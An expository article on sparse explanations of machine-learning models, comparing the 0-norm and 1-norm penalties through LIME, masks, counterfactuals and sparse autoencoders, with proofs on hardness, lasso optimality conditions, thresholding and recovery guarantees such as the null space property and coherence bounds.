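# Choosing features with the 1-norm instead of the 0-norm in sparse explanations

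## What is a sparse explanation search looking for, and why is it hard?

A sparse explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's behaviour with as few features as possible. A feature is any quantity the explanation may mention, such as a word in an email, a patch of an image, an applicant's income or a pattern of activity inside a neural network. Large models combine thousands or millions of features, too many for anyone to follow. Even linear models, which add up weighted features and are considered easy to read, can have this problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, a user cannot grasp why the model made it, even if they can see every weight.

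Most methods keep an explanation short by minimising the sum of the absolute values of its weights, because minimising the number of features directly takes a great deal of computation. The two approaches often select the same features, but when they select different ones, the difference matters to anyone who reads the explanation as a true account of the model.

### Four searches with one form

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, explains single predictions. It randomly switches parts of the input on and off, such as words in a text or patches in an image, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a small linear model to the results, counting the samples closest to the original input most heavily. The user sees at most K words or patches, with their weights in the linear model.

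A mask is a related kind of explanation for images. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest region that, when blurred, stops the classifier from recognising the object. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the smallest such change. In their example, a lender rejected an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000.

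The remaining search rewrites a model's internal activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Sparse autoencoders, which are small neural networks, do this for language models. Learning the collection from data is an older idea. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) traces it to the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field, who learned a collection from patches of natural images in 1996, when signal processing used ready-made ones.

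All of these searches choose a vector $w$, a list of numbers with one entry per candidate feature. If an entry is zero, the explanation doesn't use that feature.

| Search | Each entry of $w$ holds | The error $E(w)$ measures |
|---|---|---|
| Small linear model | the weight of a word or patch | the mismatch with the model's outputs near the input |
| Mask | how strongly the mask blurs a pixel | the class score that survives the blurring |
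| Counterfactual | the change in one variable | the distance from the desired output |
| Decomposition of activations | the strength of one direction | the part of the activations that the sum fails to reproduce |

Write $\|w\|_0$ for the number of nonzero entries. The search then takes one of two forms:

$$\min_w \; E(w) + \lambda \|w\|_0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_w \; E(w) \;\text{ subject to }\; \|w\|_0 \le k.$$

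The penalised form adds a penalty $\lambda$ to the error for each feature, so a feature enters only if it lowers the error by more than $\lambda$. Mairal and colleagues note that choosing a model by the Akaike or the Bayesian information criterion, two standard rules from the 1970s, amounts to using this form with a particular $\lambda$. The other form allows at most $k$ features, as LIME does with its K.

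Herlands, Neill and colleagues (2015) remark in *Lass0* that every solution of the penalised form also solves the budget form for some $k$, but not the other way round. Suppose the smallest possible error is 10 with no features, 9 with one and 2 with two. In the penalised form, one feature beats none only when $\lambda$ is below 1 and beats two only when $\lambda$ is above 7. No $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so the penalised form never selects the best single feature, whereas the budget form does when $k = 1$.

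### The count and the sum

The support of a weight vector is the set of features with nonzero weight, so the support of $w = (3, 0, -0.5)$ consists of features 1 and 3. The 0-norm of $w$ is the size of its support, which is 2. Its 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, $3 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5$. The dictionary is the collection of feature directions that the explanation can use. If we store these directions as the columns $a_1, a_2, a_3$ of a matrix $A$, the explanation is the sum $Aw = 3a_1 - 0.5a_3$.

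Despite its name, the 0-norm is not a norm. A norm measures length, so doubling a vector must double its norm. Doubling $w$ gives $(6, 0, -1)$, which doubles the 1-norm to 7 but leaves the number of nonzero entries at 2. This scaling rule is the only requirement for a norm that the 0-norm breaks. It satisfies the triangle inequality because the sum of two vectors cannot have more nonzero entries than the two vectors have in total. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) use this fact in their proofs in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*.

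An entry of 0.0001 adds as much to the 0-norm as an entry of 3, and its contribution disappears only when the entry reaches zero. An algorithm that improves $w$ in small steps therefore can't use the 0-norm to decide which entries to reduce. It can use the 1-norm, which falls steadily as any entry shrinks. But the 1-norm also depends on units. If feature 1 is an income in thousands of pounds with a weight of 3, the same explanation written in pounds has a weight of 0.003, and the 1-norm drops from 3.5 to 0.503. Bruckstein and colleagues warn that the 1-norm favours features whose columns hold large numbers, and they correct for this by weighting each entry by the length of its column.

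### The cost of an exact search

For a given set of features, finding the best weights is ordinary least squares, which takes little compute. The search is hard because there are so many possible sets. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose 10 features out of 100, and a computer that fitted a million sets per second would need 200 days to try them all. With 200 candidate features, there are about 22 quadrillion ways, and the same computer would need about 700 years.

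A cleverer algorithm is very unlikely to avoid the enumeration in general. *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (Natarajan, 1995) proves that, given a matrix $A$, a target $b$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, it is NP-hard to find the vector $w$ with the fewest nonzero entries among those satisfying $\|Aw - b\|_2 \le \epsilon$. A method that solved every instance in time polynomial in its size would yield polynomial-time methods for a huge family of scheduling, packing and routing problems, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

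The proof translates a problem known to be hard, exact cover by 3-sets, into a feature search. The problem is to decide, given $m$ items and a list of triples of items, whether some of the triples together contain every item exactly once. Each triple becomes a feature, a column with a 1 for each of its three items and 0 elsewhere, and the target is a column of ones. An explanation that leaves an item uncovered has an error of 1 in that entry, so with a tolerance below 1 the chosen triples have to cover every item. Since each triple covers three items, this takes at least $m/3$ features, and exactly $m/3$ are enough only if the chosen triples do not overlap. Any method that finds the smallest number of features therefore also solves exact cover by 3-sets.

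Natarajan's theorem covers the version with a fixed tolerance. Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda proved the budget version NP-hard in 1997. The penalised version took longer, according to NGuyen, Soussen and colleagues. In *NP-hardness of $\ell_{0}$ minimization problems*, they found that two earlier proofs did not apply to the 0-norm and gave a new one by adapting Natarajan's construction. The new proof works for $\lambda$ below 3, a threshold that changes if one rescales $A$ and $b$ together.

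All of these results concern linear sums, so they apply directly to LIME's final fit and to decomposition with a given dictionary. The theorems don't cover a neural network's response to a mask or an altered input, because that response is a different kind of function.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Assuming P ≠ NP, it rules out a fast method that solves every instance, but many instances can still be easy. If the columns of the dictionary are orthogonal, meaning that no feature overlaps with any other, Mairal and colleagues show that one can find the exact answer by computing the match between each feature and the target and keeping the $k$ largest. Exact solvers also solve many instances that are not orthogonal. Alongside the hardness result, Natarajan proves that a greedy method, which adds one feature at a time, uses at most a certain multiple of the optimal number of features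 for half the tolerance. The multiple grows with the logarithm of $\|b\|_2/\epsilon$ and becomes large when the columns are nearly dependent. Some loss of this sort is unavoidable in general for fast methods. NGuyen and colleagues cite a proof that even coming within a factor slightly below $\ln n$ of the smallest count, where $n$ is the number of features, is NP-hard.

### What the 1-norm makes easy

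Replace the count with the 1-norm and consider the noiseless problem, in which the explanation has to match the target exactly: minimise $\|w\|_1$ subject to $Aw = b$. Absolute values are not linear, but a small trick removes them. Split $w$ into a positive part $u$ and a negative part $v$, so that $w = u - v$, and solve

$$\min_{u,\,v} \; \sum_i (u_i + v_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(u - v) = b, \quad u \ge 0, \; v \ge 0.$$

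For $w = (3, 0, -0.5)$, the parts are $u = (3, 0, 0)$ and $v = (0, 0, 0.5)$, and their entries add up to 3.5, the 1-norm of $w$. At the minimum, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are never both positive for the same feature, because subtracting the smaller from both would leave $w$ unchanged and lower the total.

The objective and the constraints are now all linear, so this is a linear program. Reliable solvers for linear programs have existed for decades, and Bruckstein and colleagues stress that these solvers reach the global minimum. A search over 100 features becomes a program with 200 variables, and solving it does not require enumerating subsets. If the match need not be exact, one minimises the squared error plus $\lambda\|w\|_1$. This is no longer a linear program, but it is still convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

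The same approach can work for counterfactuals. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) formulates the search for the closest counterfactual as a linear program when the model is linear and distance is measured by a weighted 1-norm. The model's linearity matters because the 1-norm makes the penalty convex but doesn't change the error term. When a neural network produces the error, the problem as a whole can still have many local minima. Fong and Vedaldi therefore look for their masks by gradient descent, a local search, while Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. Masks also have to be relaxed, since a pixel is naturally either in the region or out of it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) observes that Fong and Vedaldi let the mask take any value between 0 and 1 and also replace the count with the 1-norm.

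### From geophysics to interpretability

Using the 1-norm in place of the 0-norm is older than the field that now relies on it. In 1973 the geophysicists Claerbout and Muir, in *Robust Modeling with Erratic Data*, recommended measuring errors in data by their absolute values instead of their squares, so that a few very large errors would have little effect on the solution. Mairal and colleagues credit this work, together with a 1979 paper by Taylor and others, with bringing the 1-norm to sparse problems. The 1-norm became popular in the 1990s through two independent proposals. In signal processing, Chen, Donoho and Saunders used it to represent a signal with few elements of an overcomplete dictionary and called the method basis pursuit. In statistics, Tibshirani's lasso of 1996 fitted a linear model by least squares while keeping the 1-norm of the weights small. The name "lasso" now usually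 refers to the penalised version.

Interpretability researchers adopted the 1-norm when it was already an established tool for finding sparse solutions. LIME sets its limit on the 0-norm, but Ribeiro and colleagues call the resulting problem intractable and approximate it with the lasso. Wachter and colleagues suggest the weighted 1-norm as a "sensible first choice" of distance because it is widely recognized as a source of sparse solutions. Lu's textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) still presents convex relaxation, of which the 1-norm is the standard case, as the step that makes intractable problems solvable. However, the 1-norm's reputation rests largely on results about linear problems, and it is unclear how well those results carry over to a mask on a deep network.

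### Fewest features, true features, right weights

A sparse explanation search is meant to find the few features a model actually uses. Suppose a lender's model adds an applicant's salary and bonus, and the file also contains a column for total pay, which the model never reads. An explanation that uses only total pay reproduces every score with one feature, and no explanation can be shorter. It is still wrong about the model, because changing the salary entry while leaving total pay untouched would change the score. The true features are salary and bonus, and here even an exact minimisation of the feature count would miss them.

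Suppose an explanation names salary and bonus but gives each a weight of 0.8 where the model uses 1. It correctly tells an auditor which columns the model uses, but an applicant who relies on it will underestimate how much a raise would lift the score. LIME handles the two tasks separately. It uses the lasso only to choose the K features, then recomputes their weights by least squares.

Showing success at these tasks also requires different evidence. Herlands and colleagues generated artificial data with a support they had chosen, so they could count the features on which a method's selection differed from the truth. For their nine real data sets, they had no true support to compare with, and they reported the number of selected features and the prediction error.

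## Why does penalising the 1-norm set some features to exactly zero?

A penalty on the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, can remove features by setting their weights to exactly zero because the absolute value has a corner at zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which has no such corner, so it makes the weights smaller without removing any feature.

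### The corner at zero

For a single feature whose best weight without the penalty is a positive number $\beta$, the penalised problem is to minimise $\tfrac12(\beta - w)^2 + \lambda|w|$. As $w$ moves from $\beta$ towards zero, the error rises at the rate $\beta - w$ and the penalty falls at the constant rate $\lambda$. Their sum therefore falls as long as $\beta - w$ is below $\lambda$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\lambda$, the best weight is $\beta - \lambda$. If $\beta$ is at most $\lambda$, the sum keeps falling until $w$ reaches zero, and the best weight is exactly zero because both the error and the penalty rise once $w$ is negative.

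With the ridge penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, shrinking $w$ reduces the penalty at a rate of $\lambda w$, which approaches zero as $w$ does. The solution is $\beta/(1+\lambda)$, which is small for a large $\lambda$ but never zero. Mairal and colleagues compare the two penalties to forces acting on a spring. The 1-norm acts like the weight of an object hanging from the spring. Gravity pulls equally hard at every height, so a heavy enough object reaches the ground and stays there. Ridge acts like a second spring, which pulls less the closer it gets to its resting point.

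With many features, let $r = b - Aw$ be the residual, the part of the target that the explanation has not yet reproduced. Giving feature $i$ a small weight lowers the error $\tfrac12\|b - Aw\|_2^2$ at the rate $|a_i^\top r|$, provided the weight has the right sign, and raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. The feature is worth adding only if $|a_i^\top r|$ exceeds $\lambda$. For a feature already in the explanation, the two rates have to balance. A vector $w$ is therefore a solution exactly when, for every feature,

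$$a_i^\top r = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) \;\text{ if } w_i \neq 0, \qquad |a_i^\top r| \le \lambda \;\text{ if } w_i = 0.$$

These are the optimality conditions of the lasso. Mairal and colleagues show that checking one feature at a time is enough to rule out an improvement from changing several weights together. The objective is convex, so $w$ is optimal if no small move from $w$ lowers the objective. The rate of change along any move is a sum with one term per feature, so if no term can be negative, the sum can't be either.

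If the columns and the target are standardised, $a_i^\top r$ is proportional to the correlation between feature $i$ and the residual. The selected features then all have the same absolute correlation with the residual, and no other feature has a higher one (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012, *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*). The conditions also imply that the explanation is empty whenever $\lambda$ is at least the largest $|a_i^\top b|$.

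The same argument works for any other smooth error if $a_i^\top r$ is replaced by minus the derivative of the error with respect to $w_i$. If the error is not convex, as with a mask on a deep network, every local minimum still meets the conditions, but a point that meets them may not be the global minimum.

### The corners of the 1-norm ball

The zeros also have a geometric explanation, which is easiest to see if we constrain the 1-norm, $\|w\|_1 \le \mu$, instead of penalising it. For two features, the weights that satisfy the constraint form a diamond. Its four corners lie on the axes, at $(\pm\mu, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\mu)$, and each corner is an explanation that uses only one feature.

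Suppose the two features are uncorrelated, with columns of length 1. The solution is then the point of the diamond nearest to the unpenalised weights. For unpenalised weights of $(3, 1.5)$ and a budget of 1, that point is the corner $(1, 0)$. If we limit the 2-norm instead, the allowed weights form a disc and the nearest point is about $(0.89, 0.45)$, which uses both features.

Projections often land on the corner because it is the nearest point for every $(x, y)$ in the wedge $x - 1 \ge |y|$. The midpoint of an edge, $(0.5, 0.5)$, is nearest only for points on a single half-line running diagonally outwards. Mairal and colleagues prove that, with $p$ features, the points that project onto a given boundary point $y$ form a set of dimension $p - \|y\|_0 + 1$, so the set has more dimensions when $y$ has fewer nonzero entries. On the disc, each boundary point is nearest only for points on one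 half-line, so projection does not favour points on the axes.

Corners favour zeros only when they lie at sparse points, where some weights are zero. *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025) therefore links the term "sparsity-inducing" to the kinks of the 1-norm ball lying at such points. If we limit the largest absolute weight instead, the allowed region is a square with corners at $(\pm\mu, \pm\mu)$, which favours weights of equal size over zeros.

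For the penalty to remove features, the 1-norm must also be able to vary. Jojic, Saria and Koller, in *Convex envelopes of complexity controlling penalties*, consider weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, as they do when an explanation gives each feature a share of the total importance. The 1-norm of such weights is always 1, so penalising it adds the same constant to every candidate and removes no features.

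### The largest convex function below the count

Other convex penalties also have a corner at zero. The usual argument for preferring the 1-norm is that it is the convex function closest to the 0-norm, the count of nonzero entries. The convex envelope makes this precise. It is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds a given function on a given region.

For one weight $w$ between $-M$ and $M$, the count is 0 at $w = 0$ and 1 everywhere else. Any convex function $g$ that stays at or below the count has $g(0) \le 0$ and $g(M) \le 1$. By convexity, $g$ can't rise above the line joining its values at 0 and $M$, so $g(w) \le w/M$ between those points. The same argument on the negative side gives $g(w) \le |w|/M$ for every $w$ in the range. Since $|w|/M$ is convex and never exceeds the count, it is the count's convex envelope.

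For a whole vector in the box, replace each entry $w_i$ at random: by $M$ with the sign of $w_i$, with probability $|w_i|/M$, and by 0 otherwise. The average of the random vector is $w$, and its expected number of nonzero entries is $\|w\|_1/M$. A convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values, so

$$g(w) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,[\text{count}] \;=\; \frac{\|w\|_1}{M}.$$

The envelope of the count on the box is therefore the 1-norm divided by $M$. Jojic and colleagues give a longer derivation of the same result, using conjugate functions.

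Stanford University's lecture slides *ℓ1-Norm Methods for Convex-Cardinality Problems* derive the 1-norm using switches. Each feature has a switch $z_i$ that is 0 or 1, with $|w_i| \le M z_i$, so minimising the number of switches that are on minimises the exact count of features. If the switches can instead take any value between 0 and 1, the smallest allowed value is $z_i = |w_i|/M$, and the total is again $\|w\|_1/M$. Because the relaxed problem allows more settings than the original, its minimum is a lower bound on the number of features. For example, if no weight can exceed 1 in absolute value and the smallest 1-norm that meets the constraints is 3.5, every valid explanation needs at least four features. When the weights have different ranges, dividing each by its own range gives a better bound.

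All this depends on the box, because $\|w\|_1/M$ flattens towards zero as $M$ grows. Chancelier and De Lara (2019), in *Hidden Convexity in the l0 Pseudonorm*, note that with no bound, the envelope of the count is the zero function, so the best convex substitute for the count is no penalty at all. This is because, for any $t > 1$, $w$ is a mixture of the point $tw$, with share $1/t$, and the origin. A convex function below the count is therefore at most $\|w\|_0/t$ at $w$, and we can make this bound as small as we like by increasing $t$.

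People who use the lasso rarely state a bound $M$ on the weights. In practice, they adjust $\lambda$ instead. A penalty of $\lambda$ per feature becomes a penalty of $\lambda/M$ per unit of weight, so choosing $M$ rescales the penalty.

The envelope depends on the shape of the bound as well as its size. Bittar, Chancelier and De Lara (2021), in *Best Convex Lower Approximations of the l0 Pseudonorm on Unit Balls*, work out the envelope for a bound on the 2-norm, and it differs from the 1-norm. At the point $(0.71, 0.71)$ on the unit circle, the count and the envelope are both 2, while the 1-norm is only 1.41. They show that the 1-norm is the largest norm below the count on the unit ball of every $p$-norm with $p \ge 1$, which is a weaker property than being the best convex approximation.

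Replacing only the count of nonzero coefficients with the 1-norm can move the minimum, whereas using the convex envelope of the error and the count together preserves it (*On convexification/optimization of functionals including an l2-misfit term*, 2016). But Jojic and colleagues observe that for least squares with a general matrix, computing this joint envelope is as hard as best subset selection.

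### Soft and hard thresholding

When the features are uncorrelated, we can solve both problems by hand and compare the answers. If the columns have length 1, the error splits into one term per feature,

$$\tfrac12\|b - Aw\|_2^2 = \text{constant} + \tfrac12\sum_i (\beta_i - w_i)^2, \qquad \beta_i = a_i^\top b,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the weight that feature $i$ would get without a penalty. The 1-norm penalty gives

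$$w_i = \mathrm{sign}(\beta_i)\,\max(|\beta_i| - \lambda,\, 0).$$

This rule is soft thresholding. It subtracts $\lambda$ from the size of every weight and stops at zero.

With the count penalty, a feature that stays in should keep its full weight $\beta_i$, since shrinking it would raise the error without lowering the penalty. Keeping the feature adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, and dropping it adds $\tfrac12\beta_i^2$ to the error, so it stays if $|\beta_i|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. This rule is called hard thresholding. The table applies both rules, and ridge for comparison, to three features.

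| Weight without penalty | 1-norm, $\lambda = 1$ | Count, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both the 1-norm and the count select the first two features. When features are uncorrelated, a 1-norm penalty of $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ always selects the same features as a count penalty of $\lambda$, apart from exact ties. So if the two methods select different features for a linear explanation at every choice of penalty, correlation between features must be the cause.

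The weights, however, differ even in this ideal case. The 1-norm shrinks the weight of each selected feature by the same amount, so the smaller weight shrinks by a larger proportion. The first feature's weight was twice the second's and is now four times as large. A reader comparing them would overestimate how much more the first feature matters. Ridge keeps all three features but preserves the proportions between their weights.

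Shrinkage follows directly from the optimality conditions. A selected feature must keep a match of exactly $\lambda$ with the residual, so the fit has to leave part of the target unexplained that this very feature could have explained. When features are correlated, the loss also depends on their signs. Tibshirani gives the weights on the selected features as

$$w_S = (A_S^\top A_S)^{-1}(A_S^\top b - \lambda s),$$

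where $A_S$ holds their columns and $s$ their signs, provided those columns are linearly independent. Without the term $\lambda s$, this is ordinary least squares. For two selected features with correlation $\rho$, each loses $\lambda/(1+\rho)$ if their weights have the same sign and $\lambda/(1-\rho)$ if the signs are opposite. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, that is 0.67 in one case and 2 in the other.

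### How lambda sets the number of features

The lasso has no setting for the number of features, so someone who wants five can only choose $\lambda$ and see how many it selects. In the table's example, the explanation is empty when $\lambda$ is 3 or more. It has one feature for $\lambda$ between 1.5 and 3, two between 0.4 and 1.5, and three below 0.4. These cutoffs depend on the scale of the data. If we change the target's units so that its values are three times as large, the third feature's weight rises from 0.4 to 1.2, and $\lambda = 1$ selects all three features instead of two.

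The lasso path is the sequence of solutions as $\lambda$ falls from a large value to zero. Tibshirani describes the standard way to compute it, the LARS algorithm, which Efron and others proposed in 2004. The algorithm starts with an empty explanation and adds the feature that best matches the target. As $\lambda$ falls, the selected weights change along straight lines until an unselected feature matches the residual as well as the selected ones do and joins the explanation, or a selected weight reaches zero and its feature drops out. The algorithm then computes a new direction and continues.

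Because features can drop out, the number of selected features doesn't always rise as $\lambda$ falls. Mairal and colleagues show a data set on which a larger penalty selects more features. With $p$ features, the path can have up to $(3^p+1)/2$ steps, or 29,525 for 10 features. Tibshirani cites a construction by Mairal and Yu that reaches this maximum for every $p$.

The usual remedy is to search over values of $\lambda$. The Stanford slides recommend finding the smallest $\lambda$ that leaves at most $k$ features, then refitting their weights without the penalty, as LIME does. Refitting removes the shrinkage caused by the penalty but cannot correct the choice of features.

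Even a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't always settle the support. Tibshirani proves that the solution is unique with probability one if the entries of $A$ come from a continuous distribution, and that it then has no more nonzero weights than $A$ has rows. Discrete features, such as words switched on or off, carry no such guarantee. In an example with 5 observations, 10 features and $\lambda = 1$, two algorithms returned these solutions, with zeros for the remaining features:

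$$(-0.893,\; 0.620,\; 0.375,\; 0.497) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (-0.893,\; 0.869,\; 0.624,\; 0).$$

All solutions of a lasso problem have the same fitted values and the same 1-norm, here about 2.39. The four-feature and three-feature solutions therefore have the same lasso objective, while a penalty on the number of features would give the three-feature solution a lower objective.

### Exact zeros in gradient descent

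The optimality conditions describe the minimum, but an algorithm that only gets close to it, such as ordinary gradient descent, may never set a weight to exactly zero. The slope of $\lambda|w|$ is $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$ for any nonzero $w$, however small, so the steps stay large near zero and carry the weight past it.

For the feature with $\beta = 0.4$ in the table, the correct weight is 0 when $\lambda = 1$. Starting from 0.05 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight to $-0.015$, then to 0.127, 0.054 and $-0.012$, and the weight keeps oscillating around zero. A smaller step size narrows the range, but the weight still doesn't land on zero.

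A proximal step solves the problem by treating the error and the penalty separately. It first takes a gradient step on the error alone, then applies soft thresholding with the step size times $\lambda$ as the cutoff. In the example, the gradient step moves the weight from 0.05 to 0.085. This is below the cutoff of 0.1, so soft thresholding sets the weight to exactly 0. The next gradient step raises it to 0.04, and soft thresholding returns it to 0, as it does in every later step.

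Neural networks are often trained without this correction. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) reports that adding a 1-norm penalty to gradient descent does not in practice make a network's input weights sparse, and that one has to apply a threshold after training. The threshold is a second setting that affects the number of features. In the example above, a threshold of 0.01 would keep a feature that the lasso excludes, while a threshold of 0.2 would remove it, along with any real feature whose shrunken weight is below 0.2.

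## When does the 1-norm provably select the same features as the count?

When features are uncorrelated, the 1-norm and the count select the same features at matching penalties. Most real features are correlated, so proving that the two agree requires limits on how strongly the features correlate, how many are relevant, or both. Mathematicians know the exact condition for data without noise. With noise, the best-known condition is nearly exact, but checking it requires already knowing the right features.

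### The null space property

Suppose the target is exactly $b = Aw$, where $A$ has $n$ rows and $p$ columns, one per feature, and $w$ uses only $k$ features. If there are more features than rows, infinitely many other weight vectors also reproduce $b$. Each differs from $w$ by a nonzero vector $h$ in the null space of $A$, meaning $Ah = 0$. Minimizing the 1-norm over all weight vectors that reproduce $b$ recovers $w$ if adding any such $h$ to $w$ increases the 1-norm.

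For a set $S$ of features, write $h_S$ for the entries of $h$ in $S$ and $h_{S^c}$ for the rest. The matrix has the null space property of order $k$ if

$$\|h_S\|_1 < \|h_{S^c}\|_1$$

for every nonzero $h$ in the null space and every set $S$ of at most $k$ features. In other words, no $k$ features ever hold half or more of the 1-norm of $h$. Lu proves that this property is necessary and sufficient for the 1-norm to recover every $w$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries as its unique solution.

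For sufficiency, let $S$ be the support of $w$, let $v$ be any other exact solution, and let $h = w - v$. Then

$$\|w\|_1 \le \|h_S\|_1 + \|v_S\|_1 < \|h_{S^c}\|_1 + \|v_S\|_1 = \|v_{S^c}\|_1 + \|v_S\|_1 = \|v\|_1.$$

The first step follows from the triangle inequality, the second follows from the null space property, and the third holds because $w$ is zero outside $S$. So $w$ has a smaller 1-norm than any other solution.

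To show that the condition is necessary, let $h$ be any nonzero vector in the null space of $A$. Since $Ah = 0$, the vectors $h_S$ and $-h_{S^c}$, padded with zeros, produce the same target. If minimizing the 1-norm recovers $h_S$ as the unique solution, then $h_S$ must have a smaller 1-norm than $-h_{S^c}$, which is the inequality above.

Since $w$ is a solution with at most $k$ features, the sparsest solution also has at most $k$. The property therefore applies to the sparsest solution too and makes it the unique minimiser of the 1-norm. The sparsest solution must then be $w$, so the 1-norm selects the same features as the count.

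When the property fails, the two methods can disagree. Suppose the null space of five features consists of the multiples of $h = (3, 3, 1, 1, 1)$, and the true weights are $(3, 3, 0, 0, 0)$. Subtracting $h$ gives $(0, 0, -1, -1, -1)$, which reproduces the target equally well. Minimizing the count selects the true weights, which use two features instead of three. Minimizing the 1-norm selects the other solution, because its absolute weights sum to 3 instead of 6, so all three features it selects are wrong.

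The count succeeds in this example because it requires a weaker condition on the matrix than the 1-norm does. Kutyniok (2012), in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*, shows that a solution with at most $k$ features is always the only such solution if and only if every set of $2k$ columns is linearly independent. Any four of the five columns above are independent, so for $k = 2$ the count always selects the right features, while the 1-norm may not.

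Models rarely use exactly $k$ features and no others. For models that also give some weight to other features, Lu uses a stricter property, $\|h_S\|_1 \le \rho\,\|h_{S^c}\|_1$ for some $\rho$ below 1. The total difference between the weights found with the 1-norm and the true weights is then at most $2(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times the sum of the true weights outside the $k$ largest. With $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is 6. Lu also points out that adding rows to $A$ never enlarges the null space. If the property holds, it therefore still holds after adding more observations of the same features.

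### A bound from the most similar pair

Checking the null space property directly would mean going through all sets of $k$ features. Coherence is much easier to compute. If the columns have length 1, it is the largest absolute match between two different columns,

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |a_i^\top a_j|.$$

If an exact solution has $k$ features and

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

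then it is the unique sparsest solution and also the unique solution with the smallest 1-norm.

The proof starts with any $h$ in the null space. Because $Ah = 0$, the term $h_i a_i$ equals minus the sum of the other terms, and taking the inner product of both sides with $a_i$ gives $|h_i| \le \mu(\|h\|_1 - |h_i|)$. Each feature therefore contributes at most a share $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the 1-norm of $h$. The null space property holds if $k$ such shares add up to less than one half, and rearranging this condition gives the bound.

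The guarantee covers two relevant features if the coherence is below 1/3, and ten if it is below 1/19 (about 0.053). Kutyniok describes an early application by Donoho and Huo, who wanted to separate a signal into pure sine waves and isolated spikes. With 1,024 samples, the dictionary of waves and spikes has a coherence of 1/32, so the 1-norm finds the right decomposition whenever it uses at most 16 waves and spikes in total. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one feature at a time and refits, has the same guarantee under the same bound.

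### A dictionary of 131,072 directions

Sparse autoencoders for language models can have dictionaries of 131,072 directions for activations with 4,096 dimensions. So many directions cannot all be nearly orthogonal. For $p$ columns of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squared matches between all ordered pairs, including each column with itself, add up to at least $p^2/n$. The columns' matches with themselves account for only $p$ of this total. The remainder, spread over $p(p-1)$ pairs, gives an average that the largest squared match must reach or exceed:

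$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{p-n}{n(p-1)}}.$$

This is the Welch bound. For the dictionary above it is 0.0154, so the coherence guarantee covers at most 33 active features, even with the best possible arrangement of directions. With random directions, the typical match is about 1/64, but the largest among the about 8.6 billion pairs would be about 0.1, so the guarantee would cover only five features. At a coherence of 0.9, it covers only one.

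The largest match between two directions can realistically be high in a learned dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that the concepts underlying natural data may be highly coherent. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) measures a dictionary's overlap by the mean of the squared matches, which can be tiny even if a few directions are almost copies of each other. The guarantee depends on the largest match, so a low mean is not enough to establish it.

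However, the coherence bound is a worst-case sufficient condition, so exceeding it does not mean the 1-norm will fail. The bound covers every set of $k$ features and every choice of weights, using only the match between the most similar pair. If two of the 131,072 directions are near-duplicates, the bound becomes too small to be useful for the whole dictionary, even though an explanation that uses neither may be easy to find. *Small coherence implies the weak Null Space Property* (2016) proves that when coherence is small, a weaker version of the property holds for most sets of features of a given size, rather than all of them.

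Sparse autoencoders can also perform well with more active directions than the bound allows. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several on artificial data built from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. By the Welch bound, the guarantee covers at most nine active directions for any dictionary of that size. All the methods still performed well when the directions were independent, but the standard ones became unstable when the expected coherence was 0.9. The autoencoders also had to learn the dictionary, which is harder than the problem the theorems solve.

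### Typical cases

Coherence looks at features two at a time. The restricted isometry property looks at larger groups and asks whether $A$ roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Its constant $\delta_{2k}$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_{2k})\|v\|_2^2 \le \|Av\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta_{2k})\|v\|_2^2$$

holds for all $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. The number $2k$ appears because two explanations with $k$ features each can differ in $2k$ places. If $\delta_{2k}$ is below 1, two such explanations can't produce the same target, and the count has a unique answer. The 1-norm is certain to find that answer if $\delta_{2k}$ is below about 0.414, a limit that later proofs raised to 0.4931, according to Lu.

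The restricted isometry property allows many more features than coherence does. The Welch bound implies that a coherence guarantee for $k$ features needs a number of rows that grows with $k^2$. Kutyniok reports that random matrices have the restricted isometry property, with high probability, once the number of rows exceeds a multiple of $k\log(p/k)$. However, computing $\delta_{2k}$ for a particular matrix is intractable in general.

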